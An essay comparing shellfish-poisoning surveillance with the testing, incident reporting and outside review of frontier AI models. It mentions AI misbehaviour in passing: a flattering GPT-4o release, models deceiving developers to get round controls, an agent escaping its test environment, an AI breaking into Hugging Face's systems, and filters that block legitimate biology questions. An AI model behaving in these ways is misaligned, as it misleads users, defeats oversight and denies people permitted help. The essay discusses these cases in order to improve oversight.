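Doctors noticed the illness first. Investigators then injected mussel extract into mice, using the standard test for paralytic poison. The mice died, but they scratched themselves in a way that paralytic poison does not cause, so chemists knew to look for a different toxin. A chemical test for saxitoxins would not have detected it.

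In 1995, at least eight people in the Netherlands fell ill after eating mussels from Killary Harbour in Ireland. Their symptoms resembled those of diarrhetic shellfish poisoning, but the mussels contained very little of the toxins that cause it. Mice injected with an extract of the mussels developed an unfamiliar, slow paralysis. Chemists took about three years to identify the toxin, now called azaspiracid.

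In both cases the broad test helped to explain the outbreak but did not prevent it. A contingency plan can shorten the delay that follows by letting officials close an area because people are ill, as Washington does, before chemists identify the toxin or a committee agrees on a limit. The United States requires contingency plans in areas with no history of toxin, which makes sense because Prince Edward Island had no such history before its outbreak.

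### The same gaps in AI testing

An AI developer can miss a dangerous ability because its policy doesn't mention it. An assessment can also leave out a known danger. Anthropic's August Risk Report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, left cybersecurity out of its core threat models, although the company's models had by then become very good at hacking.

Open-ended testing is the nearest AI equivalent to the mouse test. Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, much as a technician might see a mouse scratching without knowing why. OpenAI released the update anyway, so a broad test is useful only if someone has the authority to delay a release over an unexplained result.

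Another gap is models that no safety policy covers. A person who downloads a model and retrains it at home is like someone gathering clams from an untested beach. Most shellfish poisonings happen outside the commercial system, but that doesn't mean most AI risk lies outside the large companies. Wild clams can be as toxic as farmed ones, whereas a model that can run at home is usually weaker than the best models in a company's data centre.

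Companies also use models before they release them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. A test just before public release would come too late to catch a danger from such use.

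The shellfish record has a small parallel to the use of AI models inside companies. Commercial fishers who ate shellfish they had gathered themselves accounted for 10% of the investigations in British Columbia. Tests on the catch they sold could not protect them. A toxic mussel harms only the people who eat it, but a model working inside a company could damage systems elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of this kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

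### What could serve as an illness report

Illness reports work well for paralytic poisoning because the symptoms are distinctive and start soon after the meal, typically within about 90 minutes in British Columbia, so a victim can usually remember what they ate and where it came from. The province's poison control centre, which opened in 1975, was the source of 28 of the investigations there.

Harm from AI has no such symptom. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model, let alone which one. The developer is better placed to find out because it can search its records of users' requests and its models' actions. A developer's report is therefore more like a laboratory reporting an unusual result than a patient calling the poison centre.

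California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. Some incidents count even if nobody gets hurt. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. The EU's code of practice is stricter on that point, giving companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Its deadlines for other serious incidents range from two to 15 days.

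These duties can reveal a pattern of small harms, but they are much less useful against a single large one. Suppose each person harmed has a 10% chance of making a report that officials recognise, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report from an outbreak the size of Oregon's is:

1 − 0.9⁴² = 99%

With three victims it is 27%. People would almost certainly notice a catastrophe, but reports would come after the harm. For the worst threats, officials therefore need reports of near misses, such as a blocked attempt to make a weapon or an agent that escaped from its test environment. Someone also has to investigate them. After OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

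### Who samples, tests and decides

Several public bodies shared the work in Canada's 1971 system. Officials in the affected provinces collected samples, and laboratories near the coast made extracts from them. One federal laboratory in Ottawa then injected mice with the extracts from both the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, using the same mouse strain and procedure for every test. It ran 2,000 to 3,000 tests a year and advised the fisheries authorities, which imposed and lifted closures.

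Growers sometimes help with testing. In California, they collect the samples from commercial areas, which saves the state many trips. A dishonest grower could pick mussels from the cleanest part of the bay, but could not choose the test, change the result or decide whether the area stayed open.

| Task | Shellfish | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Public authority | Mostly the developer |
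| Collecting the evidence | Officials, sometimes growers | Mostly the developer |
| Running the test | Public or approved laboratory | Developer, with some outside evaluators |
| Deciding what to do | Public authority | Developer |

A developer has some good reasons to do its own testing. It knows the model best, can test it during training and doesn't have to send its most valuable secrets to anyone else. But the people who interpret borderline results work for a company that wants to sell the model.

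### METR's criticism of the August Risk Report

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can add. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR was able to read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

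METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Similarly, a mussel that tests at 79 is under the limit of 80, but a grower who said only that it had passed would leave out the most useful part of the result, which is how close it came to the limit.

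METR had found a larger problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It did not think the section on automated research supported its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed (METR, 2026). Outside review can therefore change what a company publishes, even when the reviewer has no power over what it releases.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither. METR had much better access for the November assessment of research speed. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the missing material mattered.

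Even then, METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence. It worked from records and interviews, much like checking a laboratory's notebook without testing any mussels. According to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. This was a reasonable way to estimate the speed of research, but it could not show whether Anthropic's own tests had missed a dangerous ability.

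Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still has another because it needs Anthropic's permission to return. METR's willingness to publish criticism suggests that this has not silenced it, but other evaluators might be more cautious.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger, so this is a serious reason to withhold the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government body that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the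 assessment published, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full findings.

Outsiders who cannot see the evidence can only compare opinions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI research. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. It had already warned that this might happen soon, so METR's findings may not have caused the declaration.

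### Official evaluation

The European Union now has powers that METR lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access to a model. Under the AI Act, it may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance. Such evaluations are closer to an inspection after something looks wrong than to weekly sampling. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over tests inside a company because the Act exempts research.

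*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of the US Congress. None is law yet. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

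Critics can fairly object that the government may not have enough experts, and that a slow approval process would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Giving evaluators access to model weights would also create another target for thieves. A government could also misuse its power to block a model, such as by punishing a company it disliked. Shellfish officials have less room to do this because they apply a published limit with an approved method, so a grower can see when they have treated one bay differently from another. AI evaluators have no comparable standard yet and would have to rely heavily on their own judgement.

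Stationing evaluators inside the companies would address some of these objections. They could see results during training without the weights leaving the company. They might grow too close to the people they worked with, but rotating them and having them report directly to the regulator would help. A fixed deadline for each decision would limit delay. The problem of judgement would remain, but the person making the judgement would no longer work for the company selling the model.

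### What testing costs, and the case for closing permanently

Shellfish monitoring was expensive for the size of the industry. Prakash and colleagues estimated that monitoring toxin and regulating the harvest in eastern Canada cost over $50,000 a year. That was about 19% of the value of the soft-shell clams, the most hazardous species, landed on Canada's Atlantic coast in 1967 ($257,000). This comparison overstates the relative cost a little, because the controls also covered other shellfish and protected processors' income. With 1,234 samples from the two affected regions in 1969, the annual cost comes to roughly $40 a sample, including enforcement.

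Some people proposed saving money by ending sampling and closing the affected areas permanently. Prakash and colleagues thought this would cause more poisoning. Without a legal harvest, dense stocks of clams would build up and tempt picnickers, who already ignored the warning signs. Professional diggers respected closures because they expected the areas to reopen. If they lost their livelihood, some would sell clams illegally, and the extra policing could use up the savings.

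People who favoured the existing system made this prediction without a trial of a permanent closure to support it. The later British Columbia record makes part of it plausible, since many people there gathered shellfish in closed areas. But the record doesn't show that more people would do so under permanent closures than under temporary ones.

Washington State's experience suggests a different danger, that officials will stop testing because they trust a precaution already in place. The state began closing much of its coast from April to October after three people died in 1942. *Integrative Monitoring of Marine and Freshwater Harmful Algae in Washington State* reports that the state stopped its toxin surveillance in 1946 because it believed the seasonal closure gave enough protection. It made monitoring mandatory for all commercial shellfish only after a 1957 outbreak on nearby Vancouver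 Island. For about a decade, officials had no regular way to check whether the closure covered the right places and months.

The argument about illegal harvest only partly applies to AI. Outsiders can't use a withheld model unless someone steals or releases the weights, whereas clams keep multiplying on a closed beach, where anyone can dig them. A permanent restriction is therefore easier to enforce on a model while only a few companies can build it. Enforcement becomes harder once others publish models with the same ability, because users can switch. If a filter keeps blocking a biologist's legitimate questions, the biologist might also move to a less guarded model, which is a good reason to offer vetted access.

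During a ban on training stronger models, chips and better methods would keep accumulating, which is a closer equivalent to the build-up of clams. A developer that broke the ban, or waited for it to end, could then make a larger jump in capability than before. A government could reduce that risk by controlling the chips as well, but it would need to monitor data centres for as long as the ban lasted.

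Washington's mistake applies more directly to AI. A developer that permanently blocks a dangerous use may stop checking whether the block works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. A developer needs to keep testing both the model and the filter, even if it never intends to lift the restriction.
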